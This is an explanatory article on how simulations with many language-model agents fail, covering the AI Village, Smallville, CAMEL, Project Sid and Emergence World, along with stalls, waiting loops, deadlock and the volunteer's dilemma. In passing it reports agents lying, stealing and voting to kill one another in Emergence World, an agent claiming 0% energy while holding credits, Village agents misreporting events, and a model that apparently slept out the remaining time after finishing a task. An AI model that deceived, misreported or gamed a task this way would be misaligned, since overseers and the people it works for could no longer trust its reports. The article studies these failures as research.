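# How simulations with many language-model agents fail: stalls, waiting loops, distraction and drift into nonsense

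## How a simulation with many language-model agents works

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several artificial agents act in a shared environment. Since 2023, researchers have built such simulations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Groups of these agents have lived in a cartoon town, gathered ore in the video game Minecraft and raised money for charity on the real internet. Some simulations run for minutes, and one has been running since April 2025.

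Many runs fail without any single dramatic error. The agents stop making progress, wait for one another, or plan at length and do nothing. Sometimes they drift away from the goal, or all start treating something that never existed as real. How this happens depends a good deal on what an agent reads, what it can do in response, and what it retains afterwards.

### One agent, one turn

A language model on its own takes in text, sometimes with images, and returns text. It retains nothing between requests. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. Each time through the loop, the model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and then reads the result. The program, called the scaffold, assembles the prompt (the text the model reads), lists the available tools, carries out the actions the model chooses and stores the model's notes.

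The AI Village is a useful example because its organisers have described their scaffold in detail. In April 2025 AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, put four agents into a group chat, gave each one a computer with internet access and set them goals to pursue together. Binksmith explains how a turn works in *How the AI Village works*, which AI Digest published in June 2026. If the current goal is to open an online shop, one turn goes as follows.

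Each turn starts with a three-part prompt. The first part, written by the organisers, describes the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The second is the agent's memory, which is text the agent wrote earlier. The third contains the latest chat messages, the agent's own latest actions and its reasoning as it took them. The model replies in a fixed format that calls one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates. The Village's server performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt containing the screenshot, which starts the next turn. Listing a single T-shirt for sale takes many turns.

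The agent gets nearly all its information from the screenshot, whereas a person at a desk would also notice the mouse in their hand. According to a memory entry published by AI Digest, on the Village's 423rd day an agent opened the project's own website, which mirrors the agents' screens live. It saw its own screen, mistook it for another agent's frozen display, and clicked on it to help. The click changed its own screen, so it took another screenshot and started again.

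### What the agent remembers

A model's context window, the text it can read at one time, has a fixed size, and hours of clicks and messages would overflow it. So after every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate by writing a note of what to keep. The scaffold then adds the note to the end of the existing memory, and a new session starts without the old events.

When the memory itself grows past a maximum length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. The organisers also set a minimum length to stop an agent from deleting nearly everything. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one agent tried to cut a memory of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, but the scaffold rejected anything under 7,500.

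A memory summary is a shortened record of its past that an agent writes and later reads as fact. The agent starts its next session with the conclusions but not the events behind them. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, quotes one of the agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." She found that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session, because they can still check their action logs, but after several rounds of summary only the conclusion is left.

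An agent can recover the lost material by asking a search tool about a range of dates, and another model answers from the full chat transcript. It can also store files on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both methods depend on the agent noticing that something is missing. Binksmith gives the example of agents that forget they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

An agent's memory is also only text, so the agent can fail to follow a rule stored there. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its memory to scan recent events for its own earlier messages before sending another, but it still sent duplicate feedback to a colleague. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". Several agents responded by turning such rules into scripts. One of these scripts blocks a duplicate chat message before it goes out.

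Other scaffolds deal with the shortage of room differently. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a town called Smallville with 25 agents, and kept a complete diary for each one. Before every decision the software fetched only the entries with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The software scales each term to run from 0 to 1. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the software last fetched the entry, so an entry that goes unused for a day keeps about 89 percent of its raw recency score. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns (2 for tidying a room, 8 for asking someone on a date). To score relevance, the software turns the entry and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings,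 and measures how close the two are.

Park and colleagues avoided summaries because they can make an agent's answers vague. With a summary of her whole life in the prompt, an agent named Isabella answered a question about her passions with generalities about collaborations and café cleanliness. Fetching individual diary entries can also fail. When the researchers asked an agent named Tom about a Valentine's Day party, he remembered what he meant to discuss there but was not sure there was a party, because the software had found the entry about his plan and missed the one about the party itself.

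### How turns and messages fit together

In the Village the agents run at the same time, each in its own loop. Sending a chat message is one of the actions an agent can choose, like clicking, and the message appears among the recent events in the other agents' later prompts. Agents can also email one another or edit shared documents. As the group grew, the organisers split the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the other agents. The rooms can have different goals. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes a day in June 2026 when four agents had to organise a real event in San Francisco while the other eleven had to surprise each other.

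Other designers impose more order. In Smallville, all the agents shared a clock, and each one stated what it was doing at every tick. In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026), a small script controls two agents, a Programmer and a Designer. It sets whose turn it is, passes messages between them and determines when to stop.

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, wrote strict alternation down as a formula. One agent plays a user who gives instructions and the other an assistant who carries them out. If $M_t$ is the conversation up to step $t$, then

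$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}),$$

where $U$ and $A$ are the two agents, $I$ is the next instruction and $S$ the solution. The software adds the new pair to the conversation and the cycle repeats. Each message is thus a response to the whole record so far. Once that record ends in a string of pleasantries, another pleasantry is a likely continuation, and the formula contains nothing that would break the pattern.

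It also contains nothing that would end the conversation, so Li and colleagues had to add stopping rules. The chat ends when the user agent declares the task done with an agreed code word, the user agent gives no instruction for three rounds, the assistant starts giving instructions, either agent runs out of room in its context window, or the chat reaches 40 messages. The message limit was added to control cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length because the model rereads everything at each step.

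The Village has no rule of this sort. Binksmith says its loop runs "forever", and a goal such as reducing global poverty as much as possible has no defined end point. The working day ends at a set time, and a goal ends when a human posts the next one. In between, each agent has to judge for itself whether there is anything left to do, and the scaffold automatically nudges idle agents.

### Three kinds of run

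The evidence on how these systems fail comes from three kinds of run, and they support different conclusions.

In a **social simulation**, the agents live in a world that the researchers built. Examples are Smallville and the platform that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) used for 15-day runs in *Emergence World*. Because the researchers control the world, they can run it again with one thing changed, which makes causes easier to find. But the world itself may cause a failure, because agents rely on its descriptions of their surroundings to act sensibly.

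In a **task team**, a few agents share one job with a definite product, such as a piece of software. CAMEL and the Programmer–Designer pair are examples. Counts and comparisons tend to come from task teams because the runs are short and cheap enough to repeat many times (Li and colleagues generated 25,000 conversations for one dataset). But if a stopping rule ends every chat by message 40, nobody can see what the agents would have done by message 400.

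In an **open-ended field run**, agents work on real computers toward goals that may take weeks. The Village is the main example. It began with four agents working two hours each weekday, and AI Digest's timeline shows three hours from 18 July 2025 and four from 22 October. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that by the end of that year 11 agents were running, and 19 models had taken part in 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each. Kozobarich, writing after the project's first year, gave the figures as 27 agents and eight hours a day. At first any viewer could type into the chat, and viewers both helped the agents out of trouble and played tricks on them. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers in summer 2025, and staff now send a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more a week.

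Field runs show behaviour that researchers would not think to test for in a laboratory, but they are poor evidence of its causes. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" because they show that something can happen, but not how often. The Village runs one copy of each model, with one memory, so a habit may come from the model or from that copy's history. Gemini 2.5, for example, filled its memory with reports of faulty software and then mistook its next misclick for another fault. A fresh copy might not have made that mistake. AI Digest has also retired agents that could not use the tools or kept derailing the others, so the remaining agents are somewhat better behaved than a random selection of models would be.

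Comparing the Village of 2025 with that of 2026 is also difficult because the prompts, tools and memory system changed along with the models. For that reason, AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a public record of about 1.14 million computer turns and 165,000 memory entries, includes a dated log of these changes. AI Digest also warns users to check agents' reports against the screenshots, since agents, especially those on older models, sometimes misread or misreport what happened. The dataset's daily summaries need checking too, because a language model wrote them without access to the contents of the agents' computer sessions.

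### Failures in the early papers

Researchers noticed most of these problems early. The three reports below cover models several generations older than those of June 2026, when the Village's stronger room was running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

In the Smallville simulation (2023), Park and colleagues ran 25 agents on gpt-3.5-turbo for two game days and found several kinds of erratic behaviour. As agents learned of more places, some chose odd ones, such as going for lunch to a bar that the designers had meant for evenings. Agents also misread the unwritten rules of a place. They walked in on whoever was using the dormitory's one-person bathroom, since dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, and they entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues thought that better descriptions, such as "one-person bathroom", would probably fix these mistakes.

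The third kind of failure was excessive agreeableness, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the training that makes chatbots polite. Isabella, who was planning the Valentine's party, heard proposals for a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely refused. Eventually she was telling people that she loved English literature. Twelve agents had heard about the party from her or from others, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, four told the researchers that they were interested but had never put it in their plans for the day.

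None of this stopped the Smallville simulation. It had no goal to reach, and its agents needed nothing to survive, so they could act foolishly without getting stuck.

**CAMEL** (Li et al., 2023) gave actual tasks to pairs of agents, also running on gpt-3.5-turbo, and the failures look more like breakdowns. The paper describes four kinds. Sometimes the assistant agent began giving orders and the user agent obeyed them, which the paper calls role flipping. Sometimes the assistant repeated an instruction back instead of acting on it. It also gave "flake replies", which promised "I will..." but included no work. Finally, some pairs thanked each other and said goodbye endlessly. The paper reports that in certain cases the agents were aware of being in a loop but still could not get out.

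CAMEL addresses these problems mostly through the wording of its prompts. They forbid the assistant to flip roles and tell it to end every solution by requesting the next instruction. A code word for a finished task is meant to cut off the goodbyes. These problems evidently remained a concern, since CAMEL-AI's documentation for the software library that grew out of the paper still lists guards against role flipping, infinite loops and vague responses.

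The company Altera put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into Minecraft. Its report, *Project Sid* (2024), begins by explaining why earlier groups of agents had made so little progress. It says that single agents get stuck repeating the same actions or make errors that lead to more errors. In its example, someone asks a villager what it is eating, and the villager answers "a bagel" although it is eating nothing. The answer goes into later prompts, so the agent concludes that it doesn't need food and stops looking for any.

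In a group, errors can also spread between agents. In the report's second illustration, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module replies "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob goes to mine as if he had the pickaxe. Both illustrations are thought experiments, not logged incidents, but they show how one model's mistake can become the basis for what another does.

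Altera's solution was a central module that makes each decision once and passes it to both speech and action, and a second module that compares what an agent expected to happen with what actually happened. With the full design, agents working alone collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in half an hour, and the comparison module measurably helped. But in four-hour runs, 49 agents together collected about 320 of Minecraft's roughly 1,000 items and then found hardly anything new. Altera reports that even this progress required GPT-4o, the newest model at the time.

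### Six failures and how to tell them apart

The early papers use their own names for the failures, and later ones often use "loop" or "drift" for quite different things. The definitions below separate six failures, though they can overlap. For example, a waiting loop is one kind of stall, and the agents in it may well be waiting because of a false belief. The signs are ones an observer can look for in a run's records, because an agent's own account of its progress is weak evidence.

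| Failure | Definition | Sign that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | A stretch of a run in which agents keep acting but nothing the goal or their survival depends on advances | The number of actions climbs while every measure of the goal or of survival stays flat |
| Waiting loop | A stall in which agents repeatedly wait for, or ask about, an event that none of them will bring about | Messages name the same expected event again and again, and no agent takes a step that could cause it |
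| Endless deliberation | Planning, rule-making or checking that keeps growing and displaces the action it should prepare | Plans, rules and checklists get longer while the action they concern shrinks or never starts |
| Distraction | A change of activity away from the assigned goal that nobody with authority over the goal decided | Work moves forward on something else, and the log holds no instruction to switch |
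| Shared false belief | An untrue claim that several agents accept and act on because other agents or their own records repeat it | Screenshots, files or account balances contradict the claim, and its only support is messages and memories |
| Semantic collapse | A narrowing of the range of meanings agents express, even while their vocabulary keeps growing | Embeddings of new messages crowd closer together while the count of distinct words holds steady or rises |

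## Stalls: agents act but nothing advances

Stalled agents look busy, so an observer has to pick something that should be changing, such as money earned or food stored, and check whether it is.

The tool list that Akkil and colleagues published for Emergence World gives the effect of each common tool. Thinking aloud and speaking to a neighbour have no direct effect on the town. Listing the landmarks only retrieves information. Recharging restores energy, and paying another agent moves credits. An agent that thinks aloud, describes a plan to a neighbour, looks up the landmarks and ends its turn has made four tool calls without changing the town. A few turns like that are normal because agents need to plan, but in a stall they fill hours or days.

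### Stall, idleness and collapse

An idle agent takes no actions, or only empty ones. Emergence World has a tool called "ignore" that does nothing. Idleness is easy to see because the agent's log contains so little, and a reminder like those the AI Village's software sends may be enough to get the agent to act. A stalled agent is already acting, so a reminder to do something may only produce more of the same activity.

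In a stall, something the agents need never gets done. This differs from a collapse, in which the agents' own actions destroy what they depend on. They may do this through violence or by using up a shared resource. If a village catches fish faster than the fish can breed, for example, everyone is productive until the lake is empty.

Any of these failures can kill a whole population, so you can't tell them apart by counting survivors. In Emergence World, for example, two of the five towns died out, one after a wave of violence and the other with hardly any.

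### How an agent stays alive in Emergence World

The company Emergence AI built five copies of one town and put ten agents in each. Every copy had the same map of more than 40 locations, the same rules and starting resources, and the same feed of news and New York weather. The ten roles, such as engineer, conflict mediator and resource strategist, were also the same. Only the language model differed. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Each run was meant to last 15 days.

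Every agent had more than 120 tools, but many worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to be in the town hall to vote and in the library to do research. Each agent also had three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary, and a list of labels for its relationships with the other agents.

The town as a whole had no goal, but each agent had to keep itself alive. Its energy, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell constantly. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the other agents voted for its death. To restore energy, it had to go home and recharge, which cost ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent started with three credits. To earn more, it had to make something that others could check, such as a blog post, a dataset or a change to a building, and then present it at a landmark called Victory Arch, where agents competed for a grant at regular intervals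 and voted on who deserved it. A pitch without a link to evidence earned nothing.

Agents could also give away or steal credits, but that only moved existing credits around. Ten agents began with 30 credits between them, and only the grants added to that total. So an agent could spend its first credits without help, but after that it needed votes or credits from its neighbours.

The agents had all of this information. The software rebuilt each agent's prompt every turn with its current energy level and the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". It also added an emergency notice when a need ran critically low. Another part of the prompt, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", included a warning that empty talk and passive watching made energy fall faster. The town's constitution had a similar rule: "only state-changes in the world environment constitute Action".

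### The GPT-5-mini town

All ten GPT-5-mini agents died within seven days. In their announcement of the results, Akkil and colleagues attributed this to a failure to take "actions related to survival". The agents had committed two crimes. In *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, Tyl (2026) reads the company's chart as showing two proposals to the town and no votes.

The Grok town makes a useful comparison because its agents died even sooner.

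| Measure | GPT-5-mini town | Grok town |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 0 of 10, all dead within 7 days | 0 of 10, all dead within about 4 days |
| Crimes | 2 | 183 |
| Votes on proposals | 0 votes, 2 proposals | 35 votes, 10 proposals |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 23.5% | 64.7% |
| Standard tools that at least three agents used | 21.4% | 56.4% |
| Public posts | 12 | 18 |
| Articles added to the constitution | 0 | 0 |

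The GPT-5-mini agents saw much less of the town than the Grok agents despite having more time, so their town's early death does not fully explain their low totals. The tool figure is based on 117 tools, excluding those for committing crimes, so only about 25 came into common use. The agents could also declare relationships, such as collaborator or rival. Ten agents can make 90 possible declarations, so the GPT-5-mini agents' score of 0.01 corresponds to one declaration.

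This town had the fewest crimes after the Claude town, which had none, and it was the only town in which an automatic search for lies flagged nothing. But a town can also have little crime because its agents have died, which is one reason Akkil and colleagues report eleven separate indicators instead of one overall score.

They label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction", which fits their own definitions rather awkwardly. Their rubric defines dysfunction as a town whose population is intact but whose actions never become coordinated, and "collapse" as a town that loses more than half its agents before the end. The GPT-5-mini town collapsed by headcount, but without the sharp rise in violations that, according to the rubric, usually comes before a collapse. It stalled until every agent ran out of energy.

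The Grok town collapsed through violence. Within hours of the start, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who punched back. About an hour later, Flora stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the law, and the punches, threats and thefts continued until the end.

Even there, agents died only from lack of energy or by a vote, so violence could have killed them only indirectly. A thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and arson closed a building for four hours, which could keep an agent from recharging at home. Akkil and colleagues don't trace the individual deaths, so it is unclear how much theft or arson contributed.

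### Did they talk themselves to death?

The GPT-5-mini town soon became famous as the one where all the agents died while holding meetings. Under the heading "Talked Themselves to Death", Tyl writes that the agents spent the week debating cooperation and drafting social contracts, and that none remembered to do what survival required. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese article on the experiment, calls the town a "meeting society" whose members politely starved. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Euronews (2026) reported only that they failed to take survival-related actions.

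The published figures give little support to the claim that these agents spent a week in meetings drafting social contracts. They produced two proposals, twelve posts and no new articles of the constitution, and a week of drafting would presumably have produced more. The agents in Claude's town did hold meetings, casting 332 votes on 58 proposals, and all ten survived.

The story could still be partly true, because none of the eleven indicators counts ordinary conversation. Ten agents could have talked in the square all week without changing any of them. A transcript would show whether this happened, but the paper's appendix has only three example histories, from the Claude, Grok and mixed towns.

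Another appendix gives some evidence of what the GPT-5-mini agents were doing. Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check every logged action in all five towns for violations. It flagged 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. None were for lying or hoarding, so all 23 must have been for violence, theft or arson. Only two crimes succeeded. The other flags could be threats, failed attempts or mentions of a crime, since the checker counted all of these. The flags are weak evidence about any single action, but together they suggest that the agents didn't spend the whole week in polite deliberation.

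The flags also show that the agents remained active. The checker's daily totals begin on 29 March, and it flagged three actions on 3 April and one more on 4 April, the last day with any activity. So the agents were not simply idle. (The day counts are approximate. The same table has entries for the Grok town on six dates, although the paper says that everyone there died within four days.)

"Forgot" is also a poor description, because the software showed these agents their energy level and the warning at every turn. If they failed to act on this information, something else took priority. The same prompt also listed three other needs, a professional mission and several civic duties, called scientific exploration the "richest calling", and urged agents to visit every landmark.

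According to the paper, the agents acted but did not coordinate. The figures support this but don't show which step went wrong. The agents may never have recharged, or they may have recharged until their credits ran out without ever making a pitch. They may also have made pitches that nobody voted for, in which case each agent did its part but the group failed.

With a full log of tool calls, a reader could tell these possibilities apart in minutes. Akkil and colleagues promise in the paper to release the logs for the runs they describe, but the project's undated README lists the tool-call data as "coming soon". Anyone can watch a replay of each town.

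### How long three credits last

Some arithmetic narrows the possibilities a little. Suppose an agent earns nothing and receives no gifts. Its lifetime in days is then

$$T = \frac{E + r\,\lfloor c/p \rfloor}{d},$$

where $E$ is its starting energy, $c$ its starting credits, $p$ the price of a recharge, $r$ the energy that a recharge restores and $d$ the energy it loses per day. The brackets round down, since an agent can't buy part of a recharge.

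Akkil and colleagues give $c = 3$ and the scale from 0 to 100, but not the price of a recharge or the rate at which energy falls. The published prompt has a blank for the interval between grants, which the software fills in. These missing values have to be guessed. I assume that agents start with full energy and that one credit buys a full recharge. I guessed the price from messages in other towns, where agents claimed they were about to shut down and begged for a single credit.

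An agent that never recharges then lives for $100/d$ days, and one that spends all three credits lives for $400/d$. If nobody in the GPT-5-mini town ever recharged, a loss of about 14 points a day would be enough to kill everyone by day seven. If they all spent their three credits and earned no more, the loss must have been at least 57 points a day. So the agents could have died by day seven either because they never spent their credits or because they never earned more.

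The design of the experiment favours the second explanation. Emergence AI says that agents had to earn their energy. If so, three credits were not enough to last the 15-day run, which means that $400/d$ must be less than 15 and $d$ more than about 27. At that rate, an agent that never recharged would die before the end of the fourth day. The GPT-5-mini town was still active on its seventh date, so its last survivors must have recharged at least once, which means they knew how to spend credits but failed to earn enough of them.

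This depends heavily on the guessed price of a recharge. If a recharge cost all three credits, the same reasoning would put the minimum loss at only 13 or 14 points a day, and an agent could reach day seven without recharging. According to the prompt, energy loss also varied with behaviour.

An agent that has money may still fail to spend it. In the Grok town, an agent called Mira held about 15 credits while announcing that her energy was at 0% and asking for one credit. She never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, and it may well have been, but if her energy really was that low, she failed to buy energy she needed and could afford.

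Other researchers have published the numbers a reader needs to work out, rather than guess, whether a dead agent had time to save itself. In the grid world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), for instance, an agent uses two units of energy per step when it moves and one when it stands still. With 50 units and no food, it lasts 25 steps if it keeps moving and 50 if it stays put.

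### When making things crowds out eating

A more controlled experiment shows one way busy agents can die out. In *TerraLingua*, Paolo and colleagues (2026) placed 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Agents lose energy at every time step and gain it by walking onto a square with food. They can give energy to one another, steal it, or spend it on offspring. They can also create artifacts, which are pieces of text that stay on the grid for others to read and edit. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 steps, so a population must reproduce to last much longer than that.

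The researchers ran each version of this world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. All the agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small model. In the standard version, food was scarce, agents saw only the current step plus a short note to themselves, and the prompt gave them little guidance. Each of the other versions changed one thing, except the one with plentiful food, which also gave agents a longer history to read.

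| Version | What changed | Average steps until the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Creative | Prompt encouraged creativity and innovation | 107.8 | 9.62 |
| No motivation | Prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755.2 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents saw the last 20 steps | 418.6 | 3.70 |
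| Inert artifacts | Agents could not see artifacts once made | 2,250.6 | 3.29 |

The creative agents made nearly twice as many artifacts each as the standard ones, but their populations lasted about a fifteenth as long. Making an artifact used no energy in either version, but it took up the agent's only action for that step. An agent that wrote a manifesto could not walk towards food in the same step, and its energy still fell.

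Paolo and colleagues had another language model read the logs and tag what each agent did. In the creative version, the agents still moved around but neglected food and reproduction. The model tagged artifact-making 4.22 times per agent, foraging 0.25 times and reproduction 0.018 times, or less than once for every 50 agents.

Runs lasted 107.8 steps on average, and no agent can live past 100. In a typical run, at least a few of the original agents therefore probably found enough food to reach or approach old age, but left almost nobody to replace them. The neglect of food probably contributed to this too, because reproducing uses energy that a badly fed agent can't spare.

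Whether this counts as a stall depends on the measure. The prompt encouraged creativity, and the agents produced creative work for about a hundred steps. Measured by survival, they were stalled from early on. They also ended up with fewer artifacts overall than the populations that lasted longer.

The remaining versions suggest that the amount an agent has to read also affects how long a run lasts. Showing agents their last 20 steps instead of one shortened the average run by more than half. Hiding finished artifacts, which gave agents less to read, produced the longest runs. Paolo and colleagues attribute both effects to mental load, though hiding the artifacts also removed the agents' main way of sharing plans. Populations with abundant food died out sooner than those with scarce food and the same long history, but they were also more aggressive, so other problems may have contributed.

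This may explain what happened in the GPT-5-mini town, where a small model read a long prompt at every turn and the warning about energy was one item among dozens. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it could be tested by running the same town with a prompt that covers only energy, credits and how to get them, and seeing whether the agents survive.

### Stronger models

Akkil and colleagues ran Emergence World on cheaper models than the companies' flagships at the time, because ten agents running for 15 days use a great deal of computing. They warn that the flagship models might behave differently, and they make no claim about which model is best. The Grok agents ran on a version without step-by-step reasoning. The published figures come from one representative run per town, though the researchers ran each town several times. They say the general outcome was the same each time while the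 numbers varied, but they don't say how many runs there were.

All the Claude and Gemini agents survived the same 15 days under the same rules, so the town was clearly survivable. GPT-5-mini's failure is much weaker evidence of how larger OpenAI models would do.

Emergence AI planned a second season with stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It was under way by July 2026, when the company's founder gave the interview published as Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). A short account of the results, based on a Bloomberg report, appeared in Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*. This time the experiment had seven towns and lasted 16 days. The researchers staged emergencies such as phishing attacks and false information, and in one scenario agents voted to kill another agent based on a claim they hadn't checked. The account doesn't cover how many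 agents survived or whether any starved. Even with those figures, it would be difficult to compare the two seasons, because the emergencies added other causes of death.

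## Waiting loops and deadlock

In May 2025 the AI Village's organisers gave its four agents a holiday between goals. OpenAI's o3 immediately started a scavenger hunt for odd Wikipedia articles. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, the hunt lasted about twelve minutes before it turned into "increasingly elaborate waiting loops". The agents then lost access to their shared Google Drive folder. Over 48 hours o3 sent five emails to the help address and got no reply, and Gemini reported the same 404 (page not found) error seventeen times in quick succession before a human stepped in.

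Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The account leaves out what the agents were waiting for during the hunt.

Later agents waited in similar ways. In January 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro posted "I am waiting" about every 45 seconds, according to another model-written summary, AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* The agent called this a "critical anti-pattern" and tried to stop itself with the pause function. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that when a GPT agent struggled to level up in a game the Village was testing, DeepSeek appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates every 30 seconds.

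### Deadlock

A group can wait forever in what computer scientists call a deadlock, where no member can proceed because each is waiting for another to act. The usual illustration is a puzzle that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each waits for a fork that a neighbour is holding.

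A deadlock requires four conditions at once, which Edward Coffman and his colleagues listed in 1971:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one member can use a resource at a time.
- **Hold and wait:** members keep what they have while they wait for more.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a resource from its holder, who has to give it up voluntarily.
- **Circular wait:** A waits for B, B waits for C, and so on back to A.

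One can check for the last condition by drawing an arrow from each member to the member it is waiting for. If there is only one copy of each resource, as there is of each fork, a closed circle of arrows means deadlock.

Most of the Village's waiting loops fail this test. Gemini's "I am waiting" messages came from a week in which the agents had to elect a leader. GPT-5 drew up a timetable with an online ballot form, but nobody published the form. The agents waited past the 10:35 deadline and switched to voting in the chat at 11:25. They were all waiting for the form, but nobody was holding anything the others needed, and any agent could have proposed a chat vote fifty minutes earlier.

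In the case of the broken folder, the agents were waiting for the humans, but the humans weren't waiting for the agents. The agents couldn't repair their own logins, but they could have worked without the folder. When Binksmith fixed the logins, he also told the agents to stop creating Google Docs and use the chat and their memories. Similarly, in March 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that it was in "a state of total operational paralysis" and would wait for outside intervention. AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) attributes Gemini's repeated bug reports to problems on its own computer, since the other agents could play the game.

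DeepSeek's demands may not count as a waiting loop, because the GPT agent was trying to do what DeepSeek kept asking about. If the interruptions had kept the GPT agent from playing, the pair would have been in what programmers call a livelock, where agents keep reacting to each other and none makes progress.

To end a deadlock, someone has to give up a resource, but ending most of the Village's loops only required one agent to do something it was already free to do.

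### Why agents wait

An agent can't wait for a colleague by doing nothing, as a person can, because its turn comes round whether or not anything has happened, and the model has to output something. Kozobarich quotes Claude Opus 4.6 on the result: "My architecture rewards activity." A message about waiting is one of the easiest actions to produce, and once one is in the record, another is likely to follow, as with the endless goodbyes in CAMEL. The Village's automatic nudges to idle agents probably make it even harder for them to wait quietly.

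Agents are also bad at estimating how long they have waited. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". When models in that paper had to pick which of two tasks would take longer, they did no better than chance on pairs where the more complicated-looking task was not necessarily the slower one. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes a similar weakness in pairs of agents negotiating a job offer. The agents' results changed when the researchers told them explicitly about the time, so they had evidently not been keeping track of it.

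Newer models keep time better if they can look at a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them to work for a set period, from a minute to 60 hours, with some way to check the time. Claude Fable 5.1 missed the requested duration by a typical factor of 2.9, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 and GPT-6 Astra by 1.2. But when the researchers removed the time cues from transcripts of finished runs and asked how long each run had taken, Astra's typical error grew 2.5-fold and Sol's fivefold.

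In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra also appeared to finish the task and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

A third reason is deference. Publishing the missing ballot would have meant taking over a job that GPT-5 had started, and developers train these models to be polite and to stay within their instructions. This plausibly explains the Village's fifty-minute wait, but nobody has tested it there.

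Finally, copies of the same model tend to make the same choice when they read similar prompts. If one copy decides to let the other go first, the other will probably do the same, leaving both waiting. This matters less in the Village, where most agents run on different models, than in teams built from a single model.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory offers a simple model of a group in which everyone hopes that someone else will act. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which $n$ players decide separately and at the same time whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everybody receives a benefit $b$, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount $c$. If nobody volunteers, everybody gets nothing. A player does best by volunteering if nobody else will and by holding back if someone else will.

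Suppose each player holds back with the same probability $q$. For players to be willing to leave the choice to chance, both options must pay equally well on average. Volunteering pays $b - c$ for certain. Holding back pays $b$ unless all $n-1$ other players hold back too, which happens with probability $q^{\,n-1}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{\,n-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

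The probability that nobody volunteers is therefore

$$q^{\,n} = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

If volunteering costs a fifth of what it is worth to each player, so that $c/b = 0.2$, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A larger group has more potential volunteers, but each is so much less likely to volunteer that the group is more likely to end up with none. The average payoff is $b - c$ at every group size, the same as if every player had volunteered.

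Real agents don't fit this model very well. The game is played once, whereas an agent that holds back soon gets another turn. If ten players made fresh, independent choices each time, all ten would hold back three times in a row less than once in 200 attempts. The formula could explain a brief hesitation, but hardly fifty minutes without a ballot. (Players who know that another round is coming do have more reason to hold back.)

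The assumption of independent choices, by contrast, understates how often nobody acts. In the extreme case, ten copies of a model always choose alike. If each holds back as often as the table implies for ten players, the chance that nobody acts is 84 percent, compared with 17 percent if they choose independently. After a turn in which nobody acts, the copies may well hold back again, because little in their prompts has changed.

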